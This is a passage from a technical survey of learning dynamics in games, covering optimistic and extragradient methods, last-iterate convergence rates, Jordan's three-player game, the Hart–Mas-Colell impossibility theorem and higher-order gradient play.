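where $g_t$ is the player's own gradient in round $t$. The bracket equals $g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$, which is a forecast of the next gradient that assumes it will change by as much as it did last time. In the game $xy$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance again shrinks by a factor of about 0.995 per round, with half as many gradient evaluations.

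Popov proved that play converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game whose costs are convex in each player's own action and whose game gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, as long as $\eta < 1/(3L)$. Orabona (2026) restates the proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*. Each round reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by the squares of the moves made in that round, but the stale gradient adds an error of at most $L$ times the size of recent moves. The condition on $\eta$ keeps the error smaller than the reduction, so the squares of all the moves have a finite sum. The moves therefore shrink to zero, and a point where this happens must be an equilibrium. The proof does not give a rate of convergence.

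According to Orabona, few people knew of Popov's result, and later authors proved weaker ones. Rakhlin and Sridharan reintroduced the idea in 2013 for online learning, where a player benefits from predicting its next loss. The name "optimistic" comes from the online learning literature.

Optimistic players do not need a tentative round. Each stores one extra gradient, and all of them keep their steps small enough for their forecasts to be good. *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) presents an optimistic method that keeps the two players' total regret below a constant in bilinear games if both follow it. If the opponent plays arbitrarily, the player's own regret still grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate against an adversary.

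### How fast play converges

The factor of 0.995 applies to one particular game. If player 1 pays $axy$ with a small $a$, the rotation is slower and so is the damping. Suppose the players start at distance 1 and use extragradient. After $T$ rounds their distance is roughly $e^{-\eta^2a^2T/2}$, and the length of the game gradient, a common measure of how far they are from equilibrium, is

$$a\,e^{-\eta^2a^2T/2}.$$

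The gradient after $T$ rounds is small when $a$ is large, because the exponential is tiny, and when $a$ is small, because the gradient starts small. It is largest at $a = 1/(\eta\sqrt{T})$, where its length is $0.61/(\eta\sqrt{T})$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, the worst game has $a = 0.1$ and leaves a gradient of length 0.061. Running a hundred times as many rounds would reduce this worst case only by a factor of ten.

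*Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) proved that extragradient achieves this $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in every monotone game whose gradients are smooth enough. It also proved that no method in a wider family guarantees a faster rate. Methods in this family apply the same fixed linear rule to the current point in every round of a bilinear game. Later work dropped one of the smoothness conditions and proved the same rate for the optimistic step.

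The gradient shrinks faster at the average of the tentative points than at the last iterate. In each real step on $axy$, player 1 moves by $-\eta$ times its gradient at the tentative point, so its gradient at the average of those points is $(x_0 - x_T)/(\eta T)$, which is of order $1/T$ for every $a$. Papers often give these rates for the squared length of the gradient, as *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) does. The last-iterate rate then appears as $1/T$ and the accelerated rate, described next, as $1/T^2$.

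The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues covers only rules that stay the same from round to round. Accelerated methods escape it by anchoring, which pulls the players back towards their starting point $z_0$ by an amount that fades over time. In its simplest form, anchoring turns an update rule $R$ into

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+2}\,z_0 + \frac{t+1}{t+2}\,R(z_t).$$

If $R$ is linear, as it is in bilinear games without limits on the actions, then $z_t$ is exactly the average of the first $t + 1$ points that $R$ would have visited without the anchor, so the last iterate has the average's faster rate. Anchored versions of extragradient and of the optimistic step reach $1/T$ in monotone games generally, and no method that uses only gradients can improve on that rate. However, the players need to agree on the round number, because the strength of the pull depends on it.

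### Slow convergence from accumulated losses

Multiplicative weights is a popular alternative to gradient steps when players choose at random among $d$ discrete actions. Each player tracks each action's total loss so far and plays action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta \times \text{total loss of } i}$. The optimistic version counts the latest loss twice. In two-player zero-sum games, its average iterate converges at the rate $(\log d)/T$, whereas the known bounds for gradient methods grow as a power of $d$. Many researchers expected a similarly good bound for the last iterate.

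Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that there is none. Their counterexample has two actions per player. Player 1 chooses a row and pays the entry, and player 2 chooses a column and receives it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 + \delta & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta \text{ small}.$$

Early on, player 1 settles on the first row and player 2 on the second column. Against the first row, player 2 would do better with the first column, but only by $\delta$ per round, so it needs on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to switch. During those rounds, the first row beats the second by about a half per round, building up a lead of order $1/\delta$ in player 1's totals. Once player 2 has switched, the second row is better for player 1, but player 1 keeps playing the first until that lead is gone, losing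 about a half per round when it could lose nothing.

For every small enough $\delta$, the players are still a constant distance from equilibrium after $1/\delta$ rounds, so no bound that depends only on the number of actions and the number of rounds can hold. In a simulation with $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of the second row fell below $e^{-50}$, and the researchers had to compute with 1,000 digits. A version that keeps total losses but uses squared distances has the same problem, so the exponential weights are not the cause. The optimistic gradient step avoids it. Player 1's probability of the second row stops at zero, the method keeps no record of how strongly the losses pushed it there, and the probability starts to rise soon after the second row becomes better.

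Orabona proved in June 2026, with help from ChatGPT on the key lemma, that optimistic multiplicative weights with $\eta < 1/(3L)$ converges to an equilibrium in every smooth zero-sum game of this kind with convex costs. The result gives no rate, so it is consistent with arbitrarily slow convergence.

### Playing the average on purpose

A year after the negative result, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a way round it for games in which each player's cost is linear in its own action and in the others' joint strategy. Each player runs a learning rule privately and, in round $t$, plays the running average of everything that the rule has proposed so far. The difficulty is that the private rule needs the gradients that the players would have seen had they all played their latest proposals. Linearity makes these gradients recoverable.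 If $\bar g_t$ is the gradient a player actually observes, the missing one is

$$g_t = t\,\bar g_t - (t-1)\,\bar g_{t-1}.$$

In the game $xy$, if player 2's private rule proposes 1 and then 0.5, player 2 plays the average of the proposals so far, which is 1 and then 0.75. Player 1 observes these actions as its gradients and computes $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$, which is player 2's second proposal. Each player's private rule therefore receives exactly the gradients it would receive if both players played their proposals directly.

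Applying the reduction to optimistic multiplicative weights gives a last-iterate rate of $(\log d)/T$ in zero-sum games. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two players with 1,000 actions each are within about $28/T$ of equilibrium in every round $T$. Tsuchiya proved a matching lower bound for this method, so its rate can improve by at most a constant factor. The reduction also works when players see only the payoffs of the actions they draw, but the rate is slower.

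The players exchange no messages, but they must all agree to average and must start in the same round. Suppose that in round 100 an opponent who is not averaging moves from 0.5 to 0.4. Player 1 then computes $100 \times 0.4 - 99 \times 0.5 = -9.5$, which is unrelated to anything the opponent has played. As a safeguard, Cai, Luo and colleagues suggest that each player track its own regret and, if it exceeds what the shared method allows, switch to a standard rule with $\sqrt{T}$ regret. The method shows what players can achieve by agreement, but gives little evidence about whether independent learners would converge on their own.

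The usual definition of uncoupled learning doesn't separate these cases because, as Tsuchiya points out, a player in a two-player zero-sum game who knows its own cost function also knows the other's, which differs only in sign. The literature therefore uses a stricter condition, strongly uncoupled learning, under which a player learns only from the gradients it observes and doesn't know even how many actions the opponent has. The averaging method meets this condition. Tsuchiya found that telling each player the size of the other's action set improves the bound from order $\log m + \log n$ to order $\sqrt{\log m \log n}$, where $m$ and $n$ are the two sizes. The gain is large only when one player has vastly more actions than the other.

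### Taking turns

Designers of poker programs have long had the two players update in turn, because it works better in practice. The calculation for $xy$ shows why the average should converge at the rate $1/T$, but it assumes that the actions are unbounded. In a matrix game, each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions, and these probabilities repeatedly reach the boundary of their allowed range. Each time this happens, the players can move onto a wider ellipse.

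In September 2026, Nan, Kroer and colleagues proved in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* that the rate holds anyway, in every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game and from every starting point. Earlier proofs needed an equilibrium that uses every action, or a start close to equilibrium. The new proof tracks the same energy as before, the squared distance to equilibrium minus a cross term. A collision with an edge can raise the energy, but the energy also falls whenever a player puts weight on actions that the equilibrium does not use. They showed that, apart from a bounded amount, the losses are at least twice the gains, so the total gain from collisions is finite. They checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

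For any fixed step size $\eta$ up to $\delta/(2\sqrt{2}L)$, the theorem guarantees that the average is within $15/(2\eta T)$ of equilibrium after $T$ rounds, where $L$ is at least the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. The constant $\delta$ depends on the game and is small if some action in the equilibrium has a small probability, or if an unused action is only slightly worse than the used ones. In the two-by-two game that slows multiplicative weights, with that game's own parameter $\delta$ set to 0.01, the largest allowed step gives a guarantee of about $2{,}450/T$. Payoffs there lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is uninformative for the first 2,450 rounds. Turn-taking has a simpler rule than extragradient but a weaker worst-case guarantee, because extragradient's bound for the average depends on the game only through $L$.

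Averaging the strategies over time is still essential. In matching pennies, if player 1 starts by playing heads with probability 3/4 and player 2 with probability 1/2, the amount the two could gain by deviating never falls to zero for any fixed step size, and it stays at or above 1/2 for step sizes up to 1/2. The players must also agree on who moves first and on a step size that suits the game, and the second player must see the first player's new action before moving.

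### From two players to a network

The calculations for $xy$ apply to many other games. In a network zero-sum game, many players each choose one action and use it against all their neighbours, and each pair of neighbours has costs that are bilinear and sum to zero. In *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games*, Xue and Bailey proved in October 2026 that a method converges in all such games if it converges in every two-player game $axy$.

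In a bilinear zero-sum game with its equilibrium at the origin, the game gradient is $Gx$, where $G$ is an antisymmetric matrix. Rotating the coordinates splits $G$ into separate planes. Play in each plane is the same as in the game $\omega xy$ for some frequency $\omega$, and the largest frequency is the norm $\|G\|$. Each step of simultaneous gradient play therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium in each plane by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2\omega^2}$, so play diverges from almost every starting point. The optimistic step converges if $\eta < 1/(\sqrt{3}\,\|G\|)$, because its exact step-size limit in $xy$ is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

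For example, let three players have the costs $x_1(x_2 - x_3)$, $x_2(x_3 - x_1)$ and $x_3(x_1 - x_2)$. The norm of $G$ is $\sqrt{3}$, so the limit on the optimistic step falls to 1/3. Any point where all three actions are equal is an equilibrium. The gradients sum to zero, which keeps the sum of the actions constant, so players who start at $(3, 0, 0)$ settle at $(1, 1, 1)$. If one player uses the same action $x$ in a game $xy$ against each of $k$ opponents, who do not interact with each other, the norm is $\sqrt{k}$, so the safe step shrinks as the number of opponents grows, much as it did with more firms in the Cournot market.

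The theorem requires every player to use the same rule with the same coefficients, though fixed differences in step size are allowed. This requirement matters because in $xy$, play cycles when one player uses extragradient and the other uses gradient play. The theorem also assumes that actions are unconstrained, so it does not cover players who choose probabilities.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, studied players who choose probabilities in games that need not be zero-sum. In a harmonic game, the players' gains and losses from switching actions sum to zero at every combination of actions, given suitable positive weights. In matching pennies, whenever one player would gain 2 by switching, the other would lose 2. Harmonic games complement potential games, since any finite game splits into a potential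 part and a harmonic part. Harmonic games can have several equilibria, and their game gradients need not be monotone.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the game, a family of optimistic methods that includes optimistic multiplicative weights converges to an equilibrium at a geometric rate if all players use a small constant step. The starting point determines which equilibrium they reach. When players interact only in pairs, the same methods without the optimistic correction move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate. The constants in the convergence rate depend on the game, so the result is consistent with the slow two-by-two example.

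## Mixed equilibria and the limits of memoryless learning (2000 onwards)

In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices. The only equilibrium has both players choosing at random. Many other games with finitely many actions also have no equilibrium unless players can randomise. Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium therefore relies on mixed strategies, which give each action a probability. A mixed equilibrium is completely mixed if every player gives every action a positive probability.

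At a completely mixed equilibrium, all of a player's actions have the same expected cost, since otherwise the player could do better by using the lower-cost ones more often. Expected cost is linear in the player's own probabilities, so as long as the others keep to their equilibrium mixes, all of the player's mixes have the same expected cost. The player's gradient, taken along changes that keep the probabilities summing to one, is therefore zero at every mix.

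A player that drifts away from its equilibrium mix therefore has no incentive of its own to return. In the Cournot market, by contrast, a firm's gradient rises by 2 for each extra unit it makes, which pushes the firm back. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's mix keeps the other players indifferent. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, ask what would lead a player to choose exactly that mix when it doesn't know the others' payoffs.

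### Two players with two actions

Consider a worker who shirks with probability $\alpha$ and an inspector who checks with probability $\beta$. Working costs the worker 1 in effort, and getting caught shirking costs 4. A check costs the inspector 1, and shirking that goes unnoticed costs 2. The expected costs are

$$J_1 = 1 - \alpha + 4\alpha\beta, \qquad J_2 = \beta + 2\alpha(1 - \beta),$$

and the gradients are $4\beta - 1$ for the worker and $1 - 2\alpha$ for the inspector. Both are zero at $\alpha = 1/2$, $\beta = 1/4$. The worker's costs determine how often the inspector checks at equilibrium, and the inspector's costs determine how often the worker shirks.

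In any game of this size, the worker's gradient has the form $k_1\beta + c_1$ and the inspector's the form $k_2\alpha + c_2$. The game Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & k_1 \\ k_2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm\sqrt{k_1k_2}$. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, used this to work out where continuous-time gradient play goes in every game with two players and two actions each.

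If $k_1k_2 < 0$, the eigenvalues are imaginary and the players' strategies circle the equilibrium. Here $k_1 = 4$ and $k_2 = -2$, and gradient play keeps $(\alpha - \tfrac12)^2 + 2(\beta - \tfrac14)^2$ constant, so the path is an ellipse. On the largest ellipse that fits inside the allowed square, the worker shirks between 15% and 85% of the time and the inspector checks between 0% and 50%. Players who start outside it reach an edge of the square. For example, if the inspector stops checking while the worker shirks less than half the time, the inspector does not check again until shirking has risen to one half, and the players then follow the largest ellipse forever. If the centre of the ellipses lies outside the square, the players settle at a point on its edge.

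If $k_1k_2 > 0$, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle. For example, if two friends each choose between two cafés and both gain 1 if they meet, then $k_1 = k_2 = -2$. Both end up at the first café if their initial probabilities of choosing it sum to more than 1, and at the second if the sum is less than 1. They reach the mixed equilibrium only if the sum is exactly 1. If $k_1 = 0$, player 1's gradient doesn't depend on player 2. Player 1 moves steadily to one of its pure actions (unless its gradient is zero), and then player 2 does the same.

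Singh and colleagues concluded that either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to the payoffs at one. The worker's cost is a constant, plus terms linear in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, plus a multiple of $(\alpha - \alpha^*)(\beta - \beta^*)$, where $(\alpha^*, \beta^*)$ is the equilibrium. Over one lap of an ellipse, the linear terms average to their equilibrium values. The product equals $-(\alpha - \alpha^*)\dot\alpha/k_1$, which is the rate of change of $-(\alpha - \alpha^*)^2/(2k_1)$, so it integrates to zero over a closed loop. In the example, both players' costs average 1 over a lap, as at equilibrium, although the worker's cost swings between about 0.41 and 1.59 on the largest ellipse.

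The players in this analysis see each other's probabilities, not only the actions drawn from them. Singh and colleagues sketched a proof that the result also holds for step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Steps of a fixed size would carry the players outwards from each ellipse, as they do in the game $xy$. The convergence guarantee applies to costs averaged over time, and most of the time at least one player could still gain by changing its strategy.

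### Why the trace is zero

Larger games have the same difficulty. Each player's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of the game Jacobian, which record how a player's gradient responds to its own action, are all zero. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, because their sum equals the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Exponential convergence to the equilibrium requires every eigenvalue to have a positive real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero. Either all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as for the worker and the inspector, or at least one has a negative real part and some direction leads away from equilibrium.

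When the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, the terms that the Jacobian leaves out cannot slowly pull play in, because the trace is zero at every point, not just at the equilibrium. Away from the edges, continuous gradient play therefore preserves volume, so a small cloud of starting points may stretch and bend but never shrinks. An asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning one that attracts all nearby play, would have to shrink the cloud to a point. No completely mixed equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable under memoryless gradient play.

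With a fixed step size $\eta$, the error factor $|1 - \eta\lambda|$ exceeds 1 if the eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a negative real part or is nonzero and purely imaginary. So unless the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue, the equilibrium repels almost all nearby play.

### Jordan's three-player game

In 1993 the economist James Jordan published a game in which gradient play spirals outwards even in continuous time. Three players sit in a ring, and each chooses heads or tails. A player's cost is 1 if it matches the next player round the ring and −1 if it differs. Three players with two options cannot all differ from their neighbours, so the game has no equilibrium in pure actions. Let $s_i$ be player $i$'s probability of heads minus its probability of tails. Player $i$'s expected cost is $s_is_{i+1}$, with $s_4 = s_1$, and the only equilibrium is $s = (0,0,0)$.

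With a suitable unit of time, gradient play is $\dot s = Ms$ with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is minus the game Jacobian, so an eigenvalue with a positive real part means growth. The eigenvalues are $-1$ and $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, which sum to zero. The eigenvalue $-1$ corresponds to all three players leaning equally towards heads. Everyone is then too likely to match, so they all move back towards even odds. Differences between the players rotate and grow like $e^{t/2}$. Each rotation takes about 7.3 units of time and multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 38.

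The spiral stops growing only because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If players 1 and 3 start out always showing heads and player 2 always tails, they settle into a cycle that lasts 9 units of time. Each player holds one pure action for 2 units, takes 2.5 to move to the other, holds that for 2, and takes 2.5 to move back.

### Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem

A cleverer memoryless rule might be expected to do better than gradient play. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that none can do so in every game. They considered uncoupled rules, which in continuous time have the form

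$$\dot x_i = f_i(x; J_i),$$

where $x$ stands for everyone's current strategies. If player $i$ has the same cost function in two games, it therefore moves in the same way at the same $x$ in both. The rule may use the whole cost function, not only its gradient, and the player doesn't have to be trying to lower its cost.

They then took a family of games, each with a single equilibrium, and asked for a rule that leads play to that equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family. They required $f_i$ to be continuously differentiable, and the matrix of derivatives of all the $f_i$ at the equilibrium to have only eigenvalues with negative real parts, so that nearby play converges exponentially fast. The rule $\dot x = x^* - x$ always works, but it is not uncoupled, because a player needs everyone's cost functions to compute $x^*$. They proved that no uncoupled rule works on a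 family that contains every game within some distance of a certain game, however small that distance is.

Jordan's game is one such game, and the proof is short in the coordinates that *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* uses. Suppose some uncoupled rule worked.

1. Change only player 3's cost, from $s_3s_1$ to $s_3(s_1 - t)$ for a small number $t$. Player 3 is now indifferent when $s_1 = t$, so the equilibrium moves to $(t, 0, 0)$.
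2. The rule must leave play at rest there, so player 1 doesn't move at $(t,0,0)$ in the changed game.
3. Player 1's own cost is the same in both games, so player 1 doesn't move at $(t,0,0)$ in the original game either. This holds for every small $t$, so the derivative of $f_1$ with respect to $s_1$ is zero at the equilibrium.
4. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. The diagonal of the matrix of derivatives is therefore zero, its eigenvalues sum to zero, and they cannot all have negative real parts.

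The diagonal was zero for gradient play because costs were linear, but here it is zero only because player 1 doesn't know the other player's costs. Player 1 cannot tell its own game from nearby games in which its equilibrium action is different, so it must stay still at all of those actions.

Changing the costs of players 2 and 3 together shows in the same way that player 1 cannot react to player 3. The matrix of derivatives must then be

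$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $cde$. A nonzero real number always has a cube root with a positive real part. Gradient play is the case $c = d = e = -1$.

The theorem concerns rules that must work across a range of games. In Jordan's game, the rule $\dot s_i = -s_i$ converges to the equilibrium $(0,0,0)$ from every starting point, but it also drives play to $(0,0,0)$ in the neighbouring games, where that point is not the equilibrium.

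Hart and Mas-Colell's other example shows that the obstacle also arises with pure equilibria. Two players each choose a point in a disk of radius 1, and each wants to be at $\phi(z)$, where $z$ is the other's point. The map $\phi$ moves points near the centre twice as far from it and rotates points on the rim by 45 degrees, so the centre is the only equilibrium. Each player has a single best reply to anything the other does, so neither is indifferent.

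Player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, so player 2's current position may already be optimal for it, in which case player 1's best reply completes an equilibrium. An uncoupled rule must therefore leave player 1 at rest whenever it is at its best reply. Near the centre, each player is then at rest only when it is twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the matrix describing the players' motion there always has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

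### What the theorem leaves open

Uncoupled rules can still succeed when the class of games is narrow enough. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in a zero-sum or potential game, a player's own cost function carries information about the other's. They also list uncoupled rules that stay close to equilibrium most of the time but leave it infinitely often, and others that reach correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on jointly drawn recommendations, and no player gains by disobeying its own. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law under which coordination must appear either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamics.

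The theorem also covers only smooth, deterministic rules in which players remember nothing but the current strategies. Toonsi and Shamma point out that it requires both uncoupledness and this lack of memory, and that rules with extra internal variables can converge in Jordan's game.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, examined randomness and recall in games played in rounds, where each player sees everyone's actions but knows only its own payoffs. Even with randomness, no uncoupled rule that reacts only to the latest round reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. As before, a player cannot rule out other games. A player whose current action is a best reply therefore has to repeat it, because the current actions might be the only equilibrium. In some games, this prevents play from ever reaching the actual equilibrium.

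Players who remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. Each player repeats its action if no one changed action between those rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random. Play eventually lands on a pure equilibrium twice in a row, after which no one changes action. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, this takes on the order of a million rounds, because the players must randomly draw the equilibrium from 1,024 combinations twice in a row.

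For games that have only mixed equilibria, they proved that players who recall a large enough finite number of past rounds can make the long-run frequencies of their actions converge to an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Players who recall only a fixed number of past rounds cannot also make the probabilities they use in each round converge. Those probabilities can converge to an approximate equilibrium if players have a finite memory that lets them keep a suitable pattern of play once they have found one. Reaching an exact equilibrium takes unbounded recall and a rule that changes over time.

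All these limits are about information. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) compare them with a topological limit, which arises in certain degenerate games from the shape of the set of equilibria.

### Which mixed equilibria players can still learn

Because gradient play can't make a mixed equilibrium asymptotically stable, So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, considered a weaker form of stability. The worker and the inspector never reach their equilibrium, but if they start near it they stay near it. The two friends move away from theirs from almost any starting point. So and Ma looked for a test that distinguishes these two cases regardless of the details of the learning rule.

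Players need not follow their gradients exactly. Any direction that lowers player $i$'s cost to first order can be written as $-H_i^{-1}\nabla_iJ_i$, where $H_i$ is a positive definite matrix (a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues). In the simplest case, $H_i$ only sets the player's speed. Let $J$ be the game Jacobian and let $H$ be the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $H_i$. Then $H^{-1}J$ still has zero trace, so stability is possible only if all its eigenvalues are imaginary. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if all the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ are imaginary for every choice of the $H_i$.

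For two players with two actions each, the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{k_1k_2/(h_1h_2)}$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are positive numbers, so the worker and inspector's equilibrium passes the test and the friends' mixed equilibrium fails. Jordan's game also fails, because its eigenvalues have nonzero real parts even when every $H_i$ is the identity. Every completely mixed equilibrium of a network zero-sum game passes, because its Jacobian is antisymmetric and rescaling by $H$ leaves the eigenvalues imaginary.

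So and Ma then studied a family of rules called smoothed best response. Each player finds the mix that minimises its expected cost plus $\tau h_i(x_i)$, where $h_i$ is a strictly convex function that discourages extreme probabilities. In each round it moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way there. The fixed points of this process are approximate equilibria, and they approach exact ones as $\tau$ goes to zero. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies an error by

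$$1 - \eta - \frac{\eta\lambda}{\tau},$$

where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $H^{-1}J$ and $H$ now comes from the second derivatives of the functions $h_i$.

If $\lambda$ is imaginary, $\lambda = i\omega$, the error shrinks whenever the step size $\eta$ is below $2\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \omega^2)$. If $\lambda$ has a negative real part $-r$, the error grows at any step size once $\tau < r$. For the worker and the inspector with entropy smoothing, the largest step size at which the error shrinks is about 0.05 at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 0.0005 at $\tau = 0.01$.

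These limits explain the convergence rate. The remaining error is proportional to $\tau$, the step size must be of order $\tau^2$, and the number of rounds needed is about one over the step size. After $T$ rounds, players are therefore within order $T^{-1/2}$ of equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors.

So and Ma proved that every smoothed best response converges in this way from nearby starting points if the equilibrium is unique and the test holds at all points near it. The result extends to equilibria that leave some actions unused, if those actions are strictly worse, because the players can drop them and apply the test to the remaining actions. If the equilibrium itself fails the test, then for some smoothing functions play moves away from the fixed point whenever $\tau$ is small, however small the steps. So and Ma expect this to hold for almost all smoothing functions but have not proved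 it. The result does not cover rules outside this family, such as rules with memory.

### Learnable equilibria and joint gains

So and Ma proved that if a mixed equilibrium and its surroundings are uniformly stable, the equilibrium is weakly Pareto optimal among nearby strategies, up to strategic equivalence. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no joint change would lower every player's cost. Nash equilibria often aren't, as in the Cournot market, where both firms would gain by making 3 units instead of 4. Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's costs in them differ only by a term that its own action doesn't affect. Such a term doesn't change the player's gradient, so it has no effect on learning rules like these. The theorem removes these terms by subtracting from each player's cost the cost of its equilibrium strategy against the same opponents.

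For the worker and the inspector, this leaves reduced costs of $4(\alpha - \tfrac12)(\beta - \tfrac14)$ and $-2(\alpha - \tfrac12)(\beta - \tfrac14)$. These have opposite signs, so any joint move that helps one player hurts the other. For the two friends, both reduced costs equal $-2(\alpha - \tfrac12)(\beta - \tfrac12)$, and both gain if they lean towards the same café.

The general proof uses a weaker form of monotonicity. In a monotone game, if each player's change in gradient is multiplied by their change in action, the products never add up to less than zero. Uniform stability guarantees only that at least one player's product is not negative. For any point $x$ near the equilibrium, that player's reduced cost is no lower at $x$ than at the equilibrium, so moving to $x$ doesn't benefit everyone. The guarantee follows from choosing $H$ so that some players almost stop moving. The remaining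 players' Jacobian must still have imaginary eigenvalues, which come in pairs $\pm i\omega$ with product $\omega^2$. The determinant for every subset of players is therefore at least zero, and a classical theorem about such matrices gives the result.

The converse does not hold. In Jordan's game the reduced costs are $s_1s_2$, $s_2s_3$ and $s_3s_1$. Their product is a square, so they cannot all be negative. The equilibrium is therefore weakly Pareto optimal, even though play spirals away from it.

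The terms that strategic equivalence removes can also matter a great deal to the players. At equilibrium, the worker and the inspector each have a cost of 1. If the worker shirked a tenth of the time and the inspector never checked, both would be better off, with costs of 0.9 and 0.2. But almost all of the inspector's gain comes from the worker's restraint, and following the gradient of the worker's own cost does not encourage that restraint.

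## Adding memory: higher-order gradient play (2005 onwards)

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers players who react only to current strategies. Players with memory can also react to the direction in which the others are moving, as a driver brakes when the gap ahead is closing, even if it is still long. Engineers call this derivative action. In *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, Shamma and Arslan (2005) found that, for players who see one another's strategies but not one another's costs, derivative action can make play converge in games where it otherwise would not. They presented an early version, *A feedback stabilization approach to fictitious play* (2003), in the same month that Hart and Mas-Colell published their theorem.

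### Responding to a forecast

In Jordan's three-player ring, player $i$'s gradient is $s_{i+1}$, the next player's lean towards heads. Plain gradient play, $\dot s_i = -s_{i+1}$, spirals outwards. Suppose that each player responds instead to $s_{i+1} + \gamma \dot s_{i+1}$, a forecast of its gradient $\gamma$ units of time ahead. With the matrix $M$ from before, play follows

$$\dot s = M(s + \gamma \dot s).$$

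Along an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, a displacement $a$ obeys $\dot a = \mu(a + \gamma\dot a)$, so

$$\dot a = \frac{\mu}{1 - \gamma\mu}\,a.$$

The fraction has a negative real part exactly when $\gamma|\mu|^2 > \mathrm{Re}\,\mu$. Jordan's spiral has eigenvalues $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, with $|\mu| = 1$, so any forecast longer than half a unit of time makes play spiral inwards. With $\gamma = 1$ the eigenvalues become $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$, and play spirals in as fast as it used to spiral out. If no eigenvalue is zero, a long enough forecast meets the condition. This agrees with Shamma and Arslan's result that exact rates of change are always enough for convergence.

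Exact rates are an idealisation, because each player's rate of change would depend on the others' rates at the same instant. Real players have to estimate them from the past. Let $p$ be a player's gradient, which in a game with finitely many actions is the list of its actions' expected costs. The player keeps a memory $z$ that follows $p$ with a delay,

$$\dot z = \lambda(p - z),$$

and moves down $p + \gamma\lambda(p - z)$ instead of $p$. If the cost of an action rises steadily by 0.1 per unit of time and $\lambda = 50$, then $z$ trails $p$ by 0.002, and multiplying the gap by $\lambda$ recovers the rate of 0.1.

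With estimated rates, a forecast can also be too long. For large $\lambda$, each eigenvalue $\mu$ gives two growth rates, one near $\mu/(1 - \gamma\mu)$ and one near $-\lambda(1 - \gamma\mu)$. Both have negative real parts only if every eigenvalue $\mu$ with a positive real part satisfies

$$\frac{\mathrm{Re}\,\mu}{|\mu|^2} < \gamma < \frac{1}{\mathrm{Re}\,\mu}.$$

In Jordan's game, $\gamma$ must lie between 0.5 and 2. Shamma and Arslan reported simulations that converged in this game and in Lloyd Shapley's 1964 two-player game, where earlier learning rules cycle.

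Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, point out that the optimistic step for zero-sum games is a special case. If time advances in steps of length $h$, the memory becomes $z + h\lambda(p - z)$ after each step. With $h = 1/\lambda$ the new memory is simply $p$, so $z$ always holds the previous gradient $p^-$. Setting $\gamma = 1/\lambda$ as well gives

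$$p + \gamma\lambda(p - z) = 2p - p^-,$$

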